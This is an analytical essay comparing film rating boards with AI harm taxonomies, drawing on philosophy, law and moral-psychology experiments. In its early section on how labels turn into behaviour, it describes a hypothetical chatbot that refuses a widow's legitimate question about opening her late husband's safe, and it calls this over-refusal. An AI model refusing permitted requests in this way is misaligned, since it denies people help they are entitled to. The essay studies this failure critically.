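# What film rating boards can teach the makers of AI harm taxonomies

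## Film rating boards, AI harm taxonomies and the two questions

A film rating board watches films, judges them against written criteria and labels each one, usually with the age group for which it thinks the film is suitable. An AI harm taxonomy serves a similar purpose. It is a list of defined categories that people use to label requests to an AI system, the system's outputs, or incidents involving it as harmful. A board's criteria and a harm taxonomy can each include items as different as a swear word and a method of cracking safes. *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, issued by the Hollywood studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, forbade both the word "damn" and detailed depictions of safe-cracking.

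People object to a swear word because it shocks or embarrasses some of those who hear it. Offensiveness is the property of causing disgust, shock, embarrassment or indignation in people who meet the content, so if nobody minded the word, there would be no reason to object. Danger is the property of raising the chance of an injury that does not depend on anyone being offended. The whole audience may enjoy the safe-cracking lesson, and one viewer may still use it to rob his employer. Some content has both properties. A speech urging a crowd to attack a minority insults members of that minority and may also get them hurt. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about where harm begins. One well-known answer is the harm condition, the principle of Britain's Williams Committee that the law should suppress conduct only if someone can show that it harms somebody.

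### What rating boards do

Hollywood's studios set up the Production Code Administration in 1934 to enforce the 1930 Code. A producer who released a film without its approval faced a fine of $25,000.

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), founded 113 years ago, is the independent regulator of film and video in the United Kingdom. Its compliance officers assign age ratings such as 12A, 15 and 18 under published guidelines, which the board updates every four to five years.

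The Classification and Rating Administration, a division of the same studios' association, now called the Motion Picture Association (MPA), has rated films in the United States since 1968. Its raters are parents with no other tie to the film industry. According to the MPA's *Resources & FAQS*, they give each film the rating they believe most American parents would give it.

The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) describes how films are rated in the United States. A group of raters watches the completed film. Each fills in a preliminary ballot, the group discusses the film under a senior rater, and they settle on one of five ratings, from G (all ages admitted) to NC-17 (no one 17 and under). Every rating except G carries a short descriptor naming the content strong enough to earn it. Some of the criteria are nearly mechanical, such as a count of the harsher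 swear words, and others leave much to judgment. The first rating on the scale, G, involves a judgment about offensiveness, since a G-rated film contains nothing that the board thinks would "offend parents" of younger children.

The Production Code Administration instead practised pre-release censorship, which changes or blocks a work before any audience sees it. Film Daily (1945) printed the studios' resolution that production managers should submit scripts to the office in confidence, so its staff could object to a scene before it was shot. If the studio gave in, neither adults nor children saw the scene. An age rating leaves the film as it is and sorts the audience by age. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America had considered that alternative in 1930 but doubted it would work, arguing that films "can with difficulty be confined to certain selected groups". The Code's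 drafters thought adults-only screenings were only partly effective, so they held most films to a single standard.

The distinction between censoring and rating is less clear in practice than on paper. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, the board does not determine what film-makers may include, but a producer may submit several versions of a film before accepting a rating. NBC DFW, a Texas television station, reports that ratings can have a big effect on box-office takings. A studio therefore has a reason to trim its film until the rating drops. The BBFC still refuses some works outright. Revealing Reality (2025), a research company that surveyed people about pornography for the board, lists material that the BBFC will not classify on harm grounds, including depictions of strangulation and of rape. The Video Recordings Act 1984 makes it illegal to distribute unclassified pornography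 offline in the United Kingdom.

### What harm taxonomies are for

AI developers and researchers have written many harm taxonomies, for at least five purposes. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, has examples of each.

- **Writing policy.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy name the catastrophic risks that each company undertakes to manage, cyberattacks and biological weapons among them.
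- **Labelling training data.** The BeaverTails dataset sorts questions and answers into 14 risk areas, so that developers can train models to handle them.
- **Running filters.** OpenAI built a moderation filter around five main categories: sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment.
- **Scoring tests.** A safety assessment of Chinese language models uses eight scenarios that run from insult to physical harm.
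- **Counting incidents.** A taxonomy of privacy risks came out of a review of 321 reported incidents.

A category can suit one of these purposes but suit another poorly. Ai2 records that Anthropic's researchers used tags such as "Weapons", "Theft" and "Hate speech & offensive language" when they studied attempts to make models misbehave. The last tag is broad, which does little damage in a research archive, where the worst result is an imprecise count. But if a filter blocks everything under that tag, people lose answers they could have had.

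How a label turns into behaviour is easiest to see with one request. Suppose someone types to a chatbot, "How do I open a safe without the combination?" In a simple design, a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples) reads the message first and assigns it a category and a severity level, meaning a step on a scale that says how serious an item is within its category. The developer's policy then ties each label to an action:

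- If the classifier finds no harm category, the chatbot answers, and perhaps explains how a locksmith drills a lock.
- If the label is "theft, low severity", the chatbot might suggest asking the manufacturer to reset the combination on proof of ownership, and add a warning that forcing somebody else's safe is a crime.
- If the label is "theft, high severity", the chatbot refuses.

The user typed the same nine words each time. If she is a widow locked out of her late husband's safe, the third outcome is an over-refusal, meaning that the AI system refused a request that was safe to answer. Other systems have no separate classifier at this point. Their categories had their effect months earlier, when their developers trained the chatbot itself on labelled examples.

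A film rating usually goes to a parent, who can read the descriptor, disagree with the board and take the child to most films anyway. The label on a chatbot request goes to the system instead, and the user may never know it exists. A refusal is therefore closer to the Production Code than to a PG-13 rating, even when the categories behind it resemble those in a modern ratings guide.

### Consistency and validity

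Anyone who writes categories for film ratings or an AI harm taxonomy faces two questions. The first is whether the categories mix what offends people with what endangers them. If a developer puts swearing and safe-cracking in one category with a single threshold, the system will be too strict about swearing or too lenient about safe-cracking. The second is how consistently raters can apply the categories, whether they are parents watching films, contractors or other AI models.

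A good answer to the second question, about consistency, does not guarantee a good answer to the first, about validity. Researchers measure consistency as inter-rater agreement, the degree to which separate raters give the same label to the same item, often using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Validity is the degree to which a label tracks what it is meant to track. A filter that flags every message containing the word "safe" as "theft" would be perfectly consistent, because two copies of it would always give the same labels. But it would flag a question about whether reheated rice is safe to eat and miss a question about drilling out a combination lock.

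Disagreement between raters limits how valid their labels can be, but agreement alone doesn't show that the labels are valid. Suppose two raters apply a yes-or-no label for which there is a correct answer, and they agree on a share *a* of the items. Exactly one of them is right wherever they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong wherever they agree. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between (1 − *a*)/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. If they agree on 80% of items, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they agree on every item, it could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

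All this assumes that there is a correct answer which does not depend on the raters, and here again offensiveness and danger differ. The MPA's board tries to reflect what most American parents think. If nine in ten parents would call a film unsuitable for a ten-year-old, that nearly settles its rating, and a large enough survey could check the board's work. (The MPA likes to cite a different survey result, from 2023, in which 91% of American parents said the ratings helped them make better choices. That is evidence that parents find ratings useful, but only weak evidence that any given rating is right.) No survey of parents could establish whether a described method opens a safe, so a panel's agreement about danger has to be checked against something outside the panel.

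### How the two cases differ

In October 2025 Meta announced that the PG-13 rating would guide what Instagram shows to teenagers by default. The MPA objected, and its lawyer sent a letter demanding that Meta dissociate "its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the film ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*). The lawyer argued that parents watch entire films to arrive at a rating, whereas Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated technology. The two sides settled in March 2026, and Meta agreed to substantially reduce its references to PG-13 and publish a disclaimer that begins, "There are lots of differences between social media and movies" (Motion Picture Association, 2026, *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts*). The association was protecting a trademark and so had reason to stress these differences,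 but they are real, and they are greater for a chatbot than for Instagram.

The Motion Picture Association's board rates a film only after viewing the completed work, and the rating does not carry over to any different version. Raters can therefore weigh a violent scene against the ending. A chatbot has to respond to each message without knowing what the user will ask later. Someone who wants to open a locked safe can ask about hardened steel, then about drill bits, then about where a certain maker places the lock, and none of these messages looks alarming on its own.

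Film boards also handle far fewer items than a chatbot does. The American board screens about 700 films a year, according to NBC DFW. The BBFC classified 1,315 cinema films in 2025, a record, and received 4,373 submissions for DVD and Blu-ray. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at roughly 29,000 messages a second. That is about the number of films the American board rated in its first five decades, which was 29,791 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018). ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion active users, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

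Messages are much shorter than films, but there are too many for people to read them all. At ten seconds each, reading a day's messages at the 2025 rate of 2.5 billion would occupy about 870,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Machines therefore have to apply the labels, and people can check only samples. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes at this volume. A film board that got one film in 10,000 badly wrong would make such a mistake about once in 14 years at 700 films a year, while the same error rate would produce 250,000 mistakes a day across 2.5 billion messages. Film boards have begun to use machines too. The BBFC built an AI tool that flags violence, nudity and language, and used it to help classify HBO Max's whole catalogue in six months. It says this would otherwise have taken its officers around 1,570 working days. The officers still set every final rating, but people could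 not review every chatbot message in the same way.

The difference that matters most for danger is what people do with the content afterwards. People mostly watch films for the sake of watching them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80%. The study examined purposes, not risks, and most of those conversations are presumably harmless, but it suggests that people commonly come to a chatbot for something they can use. A chatbot's user can also ask follow-up questions that a viewer of a heist film cannot, such as which model of safe that was or what to do when the drill slips.

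Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gets from content and could not easily have got elsewhere. A swear word gives no uplift, while a heist scene might give a little, which is what the Code's drafters feared. Detailed instructions for a particular lock might give a lot, or none if the manufacturer has already put the manual online. A rater can't judge uplift from the message alone, because it depends on what is already published and what the person asking can already do.

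## How harm differs from offence in argument and law

### Mill's principle and Feinberg's addition

The Williams Committee's harm condition comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". He thought neither a man's own good nor his neighbours' dislike of how he lives was a sufficient reason to coerce him. This harm principle limits interference without requiring society to stop everything that hurts somebody. For example, a candidate who gets a job disappoints the ones who don't, but Mill thought they had no complaint unless the winner had used force, fraud or treachery.

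Mill did accept offence as a reason for the state to forbid some acts in public. These acts directly injure only the person who does them, but doing them in public violates good manners. He mentioned indecency only briefly and wrote much more about the sale of poisons, which can kill but also have useful purposes. He pointed out that almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He would have let the state require a warning label, or make the shopkeeper record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He would not have required a doctor's certificate for every sale, since that would put poison out of reach of some people with a good use for it.

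The American philosopher Joel Feinberg took up the question that Mill had skipped. His book *Offense to Others* (1985) defends an offence principle alongside the harm principle. As Simpson (2018) states it in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, the principle holds that preventing serious offence to other people is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, if the prohibition would probably work and nothing less burdensome would work as well. Feinberg argued for it with a series of stories set on a bus. You are on your way to an important appointment, and the passengers around you start to eat vomit, or have sex with an animal, or mutilate a corpse. You will be no worse off tomorrow than you were yesterday, so on Feinberg's account they have not harmed you. But you can't reasonably get off, and you can't think about anything else. He compared the experience to a stench or a piercing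 noise, which the law already treats as a nuisance.

Even a good reason for prohibiting conduct can be outweighed, so Feinberg wanted legislators to weigh the seriousness of the offence against the value of the conduct. Seriousness depends on how intense the offence is, how long it lasts, how many people would feel it, how easily they could avoid it, and whether they knowingly exposed themselves to it. A pornographic film therefore causes less serious offence in an adult cinema, where people have to go and buy a ticket, than it would on a billboard. The value of the conduct depends on how much it matters to the person doing it and how useful it is to everyone else, and free expression always has some value. Legislators should also consider whether the person could do it at another time or place with less offence, and count spite against him. Feinberg gave no units for measuring these factors,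 and two honest legislators could consider them all and still vote on opposite sides.

Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, so applying his definition requires a theory of interests. Simpson borrows a simpler test from the philosopher Douglas Husak. People can be harmed without knowing it, but they can't be offended without feeling it. For example, a woman whose savings have vanished from her account is harmed before she opens the statement, but she can't take offence at a joke she never hears about.

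Simester and von Hirsch (2002) argue in *Rethinking the Offense Principle* that Feinberg should have asked whether people have good reasons for being offended. If enough people came to find begging unbearable, Feinberg's balancing test could favour banning it even though the beggars had no other income. Similarly, in a town with a convention against people of different races touching in public, a mixed-race couple holding hands might upset almost everyone without doing anything wrong. Simester and von Hirsch therefore count offence only when the conduct also wrongs somebody, usually by treating them without respect.

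Feinberg's defenders can answer that he weighted his test to favour liberty and required the affront to be both great and widespread. Those safeguards protect a harmless minority only if the public is fairly tolerant. Thresholds that an AI developer set by counting complaints would have the same weakness. Simpson also worries that rules against offence train people to take more offence. He supports this with examples but no measurements, so it is best treated as a conjecture.

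### The Williams Committee's two remedies

In 1977 Britain's Labour government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams to review the law on obscenity and film censorship. The law depended largely on whether material tended to "deprave and corrupt" its audience, and hardly anyone could say what that meant. The committee took written evidence from about 150 organisations and nearly 1,400 individuals, and reported unanimously in November 1979. It proposed replacing the old vocabulary with two grounds for control, each with its own remedy.

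The committee accepted harm as the only ground for prohibition. *Setting the censorship standard* (Petley, 2009) recounts that the committee also wanted harm proved "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of a criminal trial. It decided that very little pornography met this standard. The exception was material whose making appeared to have involved the sexual exploitation of someone under 16 or actual physical injury. This harm occurs during production, whatever effect the pictures have on buyers, and banning the pictures takes away the profit from making them.

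Offence could justify restricting material but not prohibiting it. Shops could sell offensive pictures only from separate premises, with no display and no customers under 18. The test was whether unrestricted sale would offend reasonable people because of how the material dealt with violence, cruelty, horror, sex or bodily functions. The committee exempted the written word from both restriction and prohibition, because a page can't offend people until they read it and no one has to be hurt to produce it.

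The committee made exceptions for live performance and film. It proposed to ban real sex on stage if it was offensive, but only to restrict simulated sex. It also proposed to keep the censorship of films before release, under a new statutory board that could refuse a film any certificate. According to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament, Lord Nugent of Guildford told the House of Lords that these two exceptions cast doubt on the committee's whole argument that pornography was harmless. The committee had in effect decided that watching a live sex show was harmful but looking at a photograph of one was not, even if the photograph showed bestiality. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1981), the minister who opened the Commons debate in June 1981 made the same complaint more gently. He thought the committee had risked "some inconsistency" over live shows, and he reported that people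 in the cinema business asked why adults needed a censor for films but not for magazines.

The critics were right about film. The committee's members had watched some of the films that the censors were cutting, and said they were "totally unprepared" for the sadism. They conceded that research had shown no convincing link between violence on screen and violence in society, but they blamed this partly on weak experiments and concluded that caution was sensible. Petley points out that they could have said the same about pornographic magazines. One of the films that alarmed them, *Ilsa – Harem Keeper of the Oil Sheiks*, was on sale at Amazon by the time he wrote.

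The committee argued that close-ups, fast cutting, sound and special effects give film a force that print lacks, and that one solution need not suit every medium. This is a reason to suspect films more than magazines, but it doesn't explain why suspicion should be enough to restrict films when magazines get the benefit of every reasonable doubt. A rule of caution can be sensible, but it has to specify how bad and how likely a suspected harm must be to justify restriction without proof. The ban on live sex is even harder to fit into the scheme, because the audience has bought tickets and knows what it is going to see.

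Critics drew opposite conclusions from the same inconsistency. Petley wanted the committee's rules for print extended to film. A civil-liberties group in British Columbia had taken a similar position in the early 1970s. BCCLA's *Classification of motion pictures* accepts that a film board may classify films to warn people who might be offended, but opposes giving it any power to cut or ban them without proof of harm. Nugent, by contrast, thought that the committee's reaction to film showed what most people felt about obscene pictures in general, and that Parliament should ban more of them. He also said that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would have stopped Parliament from passing its laws on race relations and equal opportunities. This is his best argument, because legislators rarely have that kind of proof and the committee itself did not keep to that standard for long.

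Others rejected the harm condition outright. Lord Rawlinson, a former Attorney General, asked later in the debate whether a thing could not be "evil in itself" (Hansard, 1980). Lord Gardiner replied that critics could believe pornography did harm and still support the scheme, since it provided the separate shops without displays that several of them had asked for. In the Commons another former Attorney General, Samuel Silkin, defended the harm condition but accepted that "pollution of the mind" was a form of harm if it went far enough. A definition of harm that broad settles few arguments. The law professor A. W. B. Simpson, who had sat on the committee, came to think that the word "harm" was useful when it meant death, physical injury or loss of property, but otherwise hid a conflict between values.

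The new Conservative government shelved the report, and in March 1982 it still had "no plans" for a comprehensive law (Hansard, 1982). Parliament did act on offence in 1981, when it passed a private member's bill to get indecent displays out of public view (Hansard, 1981). It was slower to return to the question of harm, giving the BBFC statutory powers over videos in 1984 and adding a harm test in 1994.

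### Arguments that offence can injure

Nobody in those debates said much about the people whom offensive material is *about*. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, and Catharine MacKinnon, an American legal scholar, both argue that these are the people it harms.

Waldron agrees that sparing people offence and annoyance is a bad reason to regulate hate speech. His reason is dignity, which Waldron (2012), in *Hate Speech and Free Speech, Part Two*, defines as a person's "basic social status", meaning that others treat him as an ordinary member of society in good standing. Suppose that leaflets appear all over a town calling one minority criminals and urging shopkeepers to turn them away. Members of that minority can no longer take it for granted that they will be served, hired or left alone. They lose that assurance whether or not they find the leaflets upsetting. Waldron (2012), in *The Harm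 in Hate Speech*, puts a newspaper cartoon of a religious leader as a terrorist on the other side of the line. It may cause great offence, but in his view it does not attack the standing of the believers themselves, and the law should leave it alone. (A believer whom neighbours now take for a terrorist may not find this line so clear.)

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a democracy which silences some of its citizens weakens their duty to obey its other laws, because they couldn't argue freely against those laws. Waldron (2010), in *Dignity and Defamation*, replies that with enough safeguards the loss of legitimacy is tiny and worth accepting, and that bans should cover only settled questions, such as race. Somebody must then decide which questions are settled. The damage to a minority's standing is also hard to attribute to any one leaflet, because it comes from many speakers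 and depends on the choices of employers and neighbours. Simester and von Hirsch partly answer this second difficulty by arguing that someone who hurls a racial insult already wrongs his target by treating her with contempt, so the law can blame him for that without tracing a lost job back to him.

MacKinnon's claim is about women as a group. Bruce, in *Pornophobia, Pornophilia, and the Need for a Middle Path*, quotes her as holding that making, selling and using pornography "causes" the violence and discrimination that define how women are treated. If she is right, the Williams Committee looked for harm in too few places. It counted injuries to performers as harm and searched the crime figures for assaults, but neither would show the unequal treatment of women as a group.

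In 1983 MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a model law on this basis, which treated pornography as a violation of civil rights. Indianapolis passed a version of it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the law defined pornography as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures and words, for example showing them as objects who enjoy pain or rape. MacKinnon excluded erotica that shows men and women as equals. So a sexually explicit picture fell under the law only if it showed women being subordinated, regardless of how many people it would disgust.

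American courts struck the ordinance down, while Canada's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about equality and upheld a ban on violent, degrading or dehumanising pornography. *The Civil Rights and Equality Deficit* contrasts the two outcomes, noting that the American courts saw viewpoint discrimination because the ordinance penalised one portrayal of women and permitted another. That objection would stand even if MacKinnon were right about the injury. Some feminists also opposed her, including Nadine Strossen, then president of the American Civil Liberties Union. The causal claim also needs evidence about how depictions affect viewers, which the philosophical argument can't supply.

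Tim Sainsbury, the MP behind the bill on indecent displays, thought the harm from pornography built up slowly. He compared it to lead, a poison that accumulates in the body and is worst for the young, so saying that a little does no harm proves nothing. It's a good analogy for how an injury might escape notice, but doctors can measure lead in the blood. Sainsbury complained that the committee had left out figures on divorce and under-age pregnancy, but those have many other causes, so they don't measure pornography's harm in the way a blood test measures lead.

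Simester and von Hirsch give a more careful account of how repeated offence becomes harm. In their version of Feinberg's bus example, a passenger who once sees a couple having sex across the aisle is no worse off afterwards. But if she comes to expect it on every ride, she may stop taking the bus and so lose something that matters to her life, even though no single couple caused the loss. The same can happen to someone who meets racial abuse each time she uses a park or a website. The argument works only if the conduct wrongs the person offended. A man who fences in his garden because he can't stand the sight of a neighbour walking her dog has also incurred a cost, but he has no claim against her because she hasn't wronged him.

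They doubt the broader claim that offence is itself psychological harm. Racist abuse has been linked to breakdowns and high blood pressure, which are clearly injuries. But most people who see a stranger undress on a bus are disgusted for a while and then get on with their day.

### Ofcom's single heading

Ofcom, which regulates British television and radio, groups the two ideas in a section of its Broadcasting Code called "Harm and Offence". The section's general rule requires broadcasters to apply generally accepted standards to protect the public from both.

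The more specific rules treat harm and offence differently. Broadcasters may show offensive material if the context justifies it, and context includes the channel, the hour, the audience's likely expectations and any warning. A swear word that would break the rules in a breakfast programme may be fine in a late-night drama. Other rules are about injury. Broadcasters have to limit flashing images that could set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and they need an editorial justification for including methods of suicide. A flashing image can cause a seizure whether or not any viewer objects to it. Context and warnings matter in these rules too, so the separation isn't complete, but an editor who reads the section can tell whether a problem is one of harm or offence. A classifier that outputs only the label "harm and offence" wouldn't preserve that distinction.

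### A four-question test

The following test is not Mill's, Feinberg's or anyone else's, though it is put together from their distinctions. It asks four things about a piece of content:

1. Who is injured?
2. By what route does the injury reach them?
3. Does the injury need anyone to be offended?
4. What does the content add to what is already available?

To answer the first two questions, a rater must name a victim and a mechanism, which the "deprave and corrupt" test never required. The third determines what kind of remedy could work. If an injury depends on someone's being offended, a label, a user-controlled filter or a different time slot can prevent it, because people who would mind can stay away. Otherwise, avoidance is no remedy. Simester and von Hirsch observe that nobody would excuse assaults on 15th Street because pedestrians can walk down 14th Street instead. The fourth question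 comes from Mill's discussion of poisons. Almost anything could help some criminal, so the mere possibility of misuse can't be enough, and a rater has to ask how much help the particular content gives.

| Content | Who is injured | Route | Needs offence? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear word | Usually nobody | None beyond the dislike of hearing it | There is only offence | Nothing |
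| Slur aimed at a person | The target, and perhaps others in the group | Distress, withdrawal, worse treatment by third parties | For some routes | A new attack using an old word |
| Graphic film violence, simulated | Possibly some viewers, or victims of imitators | Lasting distress, imitation | No, though shock is the usual effect | Usually little |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | The person shown | Other people see it, believe it or use it against her | No | An image that did not exist before |
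| Weapon instructions | Victims of an attack | A reader builds the weapon and uses it | No | Anything from nothing to a great deal |

Swearing is easy to deal with. A chatbot user who asks for a limerick with swearing in it has presumably consented to it, and a setting can block it for everyone else.

The slur is harder because it injures in several ways at once. If the target stops using a forum because she can't bear what she reads there, offence causes her injury, and a good filter might prevent it. If other members read the abuse and start to treat her as a lesser person, hiding it from her doesn't prevent that harm. The answer to the fourth question depends on how someone uses the word. Everybody already knows it, so a dictionary entry or history lesson that quotes it adds nothing, but a message that uses it against a named woman wrongs her again each time someone sends it. A category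 called "slurs" would group these different uses together.

Graphic violence in a film mostly shocks people, and an age rating with a content descriptor deals with that. The case for restricting it further depends on whether some viewers suffer lasting distress or imitate what they see. That is a question for experiments, and the Williams Committee showed how easily a rater can mistake revulsion for evidence of harm. If someone was actually hurt to make the film, it has caused harm whatever its effect on viewers, and the committee's own ground for a ban applies.

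A sexual deepfake is a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person, usually made with AI and without that person's consent. The Williams scheme would have handled sexual deepfakes poorly. It would have allowed a deepfake of an adult to be sold in restricted shops, because making one need not physically injure anyone and the rule about children wouldn't apply. But a woman shown in a deepfake can lose her reputation, her job or her safety because of people who aren't offended by it and may enjoy it, and she may not even know it exists. A "fake" label might stop some viewers from believing it, but it wouldn't stop people from sharing it to humiliate her.

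A dry technical document on building a weapon may offend nobody and still be the most dangerous item on the list, so a rater who goes by her own discomfort will miss it. The possible injury is the same, and equally grave, whether the text is an encyclopaedia's account of how a type of weapon works or a tested procedure that gets a builder past the step where most attempts fail. Only the fourth question, about uplift, distinguishes the two texts, and a rater can't answer it from the content alone.

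## Experiments on harm judgments and on the effects of depictions

### Offensive acts without a victim

A rater who uses the four-question test must first name who is injured. Psychologists have asked ordinary people much the same question about stories written so that the answer should be nobody. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, interviewed 360 people in Brazil and the United States. In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately where nobody can see them, and a son breaks his promise to visit his mother's grave. In a story told only to the adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Nobody in these stories has to watch the acts, unlike the passengers on Feinberg's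 bus.

The researchers recruited richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. Half were adults and half were children aged 10 to 12. After each story the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the person, whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether it was all right for countries to have different customs about it. Anyone who called one country's custom bad was treating the act as wrong everywhere, as most people treat theft. The adults' answers, averaged over the five stories, were as follows.

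| Adults | Saw some harm | Would be bothered | Would stop or punish | Wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 65% | 19% | 14% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34% | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51% | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Recife, poorer | 40% | 61% | 63% | 70% |

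The Philadelphia students found the stories nearly as unpleasant as the poorer Philadelphians did, and saw only slightly less harm in them. But 10% of the students wanted someone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 80% of the poorer group. Perceived harm doesn't explain the gap. When Haidt and colleagues counted only the cases in which people said the act hurt nobody but would bother them, support for stopping or punishing the act averaged 16% among the students and 78% among the poorer Philadelphians.

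They also checked whether people's answers about hurt or about bother better matched their verdicts on whether an act was wrong everywhere. In the four most permissive groups, answers about hurt matched the verdict in 66% of cases and answers about bother in 55%. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% for hurt and 70% for bother. So people can often tell offence from injury if an interviewer asks about injury directly, but many still condemn the act. A form that asks raters only whether a text is "unacceptable" would record both kinds of objection under one label.

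The interviewers recruited adults differently in each city. In Philadelphia they paid passers-by $3, while in Porto Alegre the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the homes of students who took part. That makes comparisons between cities rough, though the children, whom the team recruited through schools everywhere, showed the same split between rich and poor. Nobody in the study was applying written rules to content, so it can't show how much a rulebook would help. It does suggest that the choice of raters matters. The most permissive adults were students at an elite American university, and the people who write AI policies probably resemble them more than they resemble the other five groups. (Philadelphia's Board of Education made its own judgment about offensive content. It refused to let the interviewers read the kissing story to public-school children, and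 they had to substitute one about a boy who makes himself sick so that he can eat more sweets.)

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward drew a different lesson in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). They think people understand wrongdoing through a template of someone who acts and someone who suffers, and supply a sufferer when one is missing. In five studies they found that people saw victims in supposedly victimless acts, that such acts brought ideas of harm to mind, and that thinking about them made people perceive more suffering. Time pressure made people more inclined to see a victim, though it should have made them less inclined if they only invented victims afterwards to defend a verdict.

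This is a problem for the four-question test, which relies on asking for a victim to keep the rater's judgment in check. A rater disgusted by a text may think of a victim within a second and sincerely believe that victim is real. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) describes harm as an intuitive perception. On that account, raters who label a text "harmful" are reporting how it strikes them, and someone still has to find out whether it injures anyone. The test's second question, which asks how the injury would happen, may be harder to answer by reflex, but none of these experiments included it.

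Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto replied to Gray on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They accepted that people fill in missing victims, but objected to the larger claim that all morality comes down to harm. They thought Gray's group had protected that claim by stretching the word "harm" to cover disrespect, as harm to authority, and impurity, as harm to the soul. They also complained that one set of tests, which found few differences between liberals and conservatives, used samples of only 79 to 111 people and counted moderates as conservatives.

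Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that people believe a story is harmless just because its author says so. They tested a later story of Haidt's in which a brother and sister have sex once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Haidt had given it to 31 students and found that most kept condemning the pair even after an interviewer had rebutted their reasons. He called this moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgment without being able to support it.

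Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. On average, the students rated the claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship at 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences at 20. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the siblings. An interviewer then insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody reversed their verdict, but the students who disapproved withdrew most of their reasons, from an average of two each down to 0.3, and 15 of them endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. All 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if harm were impossible.

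The third study looked for people who truly had no reasons for their judgments. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the siblings had come to no harm and that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of the 14 had disapproved of what the siblings did, and after interviews only one still defended a judgment he couldn't support.

These were small groups of American students. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) also objects to excluding everyone who endorses a reason, since people can endorse a reason that played no part in their judgment. Researchers have since reported dumbfounding in Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern samples. The criticism weakens the 1993 study less, since its interviewers did not argue with participants and only the kissing story led a majority of adults to mention harm. But it does show that an instruction can change what people write down without changing what they believe.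 If an AI developer told contractors to ignore offence and label only danger, the contractors might stop mentioning disgust but still let it guide them.

People may also make the opposite mistake and fail to see a harmful act as wrong. Royzman and Borislow (2022) argued from a series of studies that people don't condemn many harmful acts, whatever extra condition a theory adds to explain which harms seem wrong. Kürthy and Sousa dispute that conclusion in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* (2024). If some harmful acts don't seem wrong to people, moral discomfort is an unreliable sign of danger. The dry technical document about a weapon, for example, can be dangerous without making its readers uncomfortable.

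### Categories that stretch as cases become rare

A rater's threshold may also depend on what else the rater has seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout, while for the other, that share fell after the first 200 dots until it reached 6%. Students in the second group began to call dots in the middle of the range blue that they had earlier called not blue, but their labels for the clearest blues and purples did not change.

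The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change, and it is one way in which category creep could begin. They then tried to get rid of it:

- **Warning.** They told 39 students at the outset whether blue dots would become rarer. The shift still appeared.
- **Instruction and money.** In a study of 91 students, they told some to be consistent and offered others $10 as well if they were among the five most consistent. The shift survived both.
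- **Sudden change.** They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in one step. The result was about the same as with a gradual fall.
- **Reversal.** They made blue dots more common over time. Students became less willing to call a borderline dot blue.

Offering a cash prize for consistency reduced the shift a little. In the statistical model that Levari and colleagues fitted, the coefficient for the shift was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with only the instruction to be consistent, and 15.3 with both the instruction and the prize, which is about 30% smaller than with no instruction. Telling raters to be consistent may therefore not help unless they also have an incentive.

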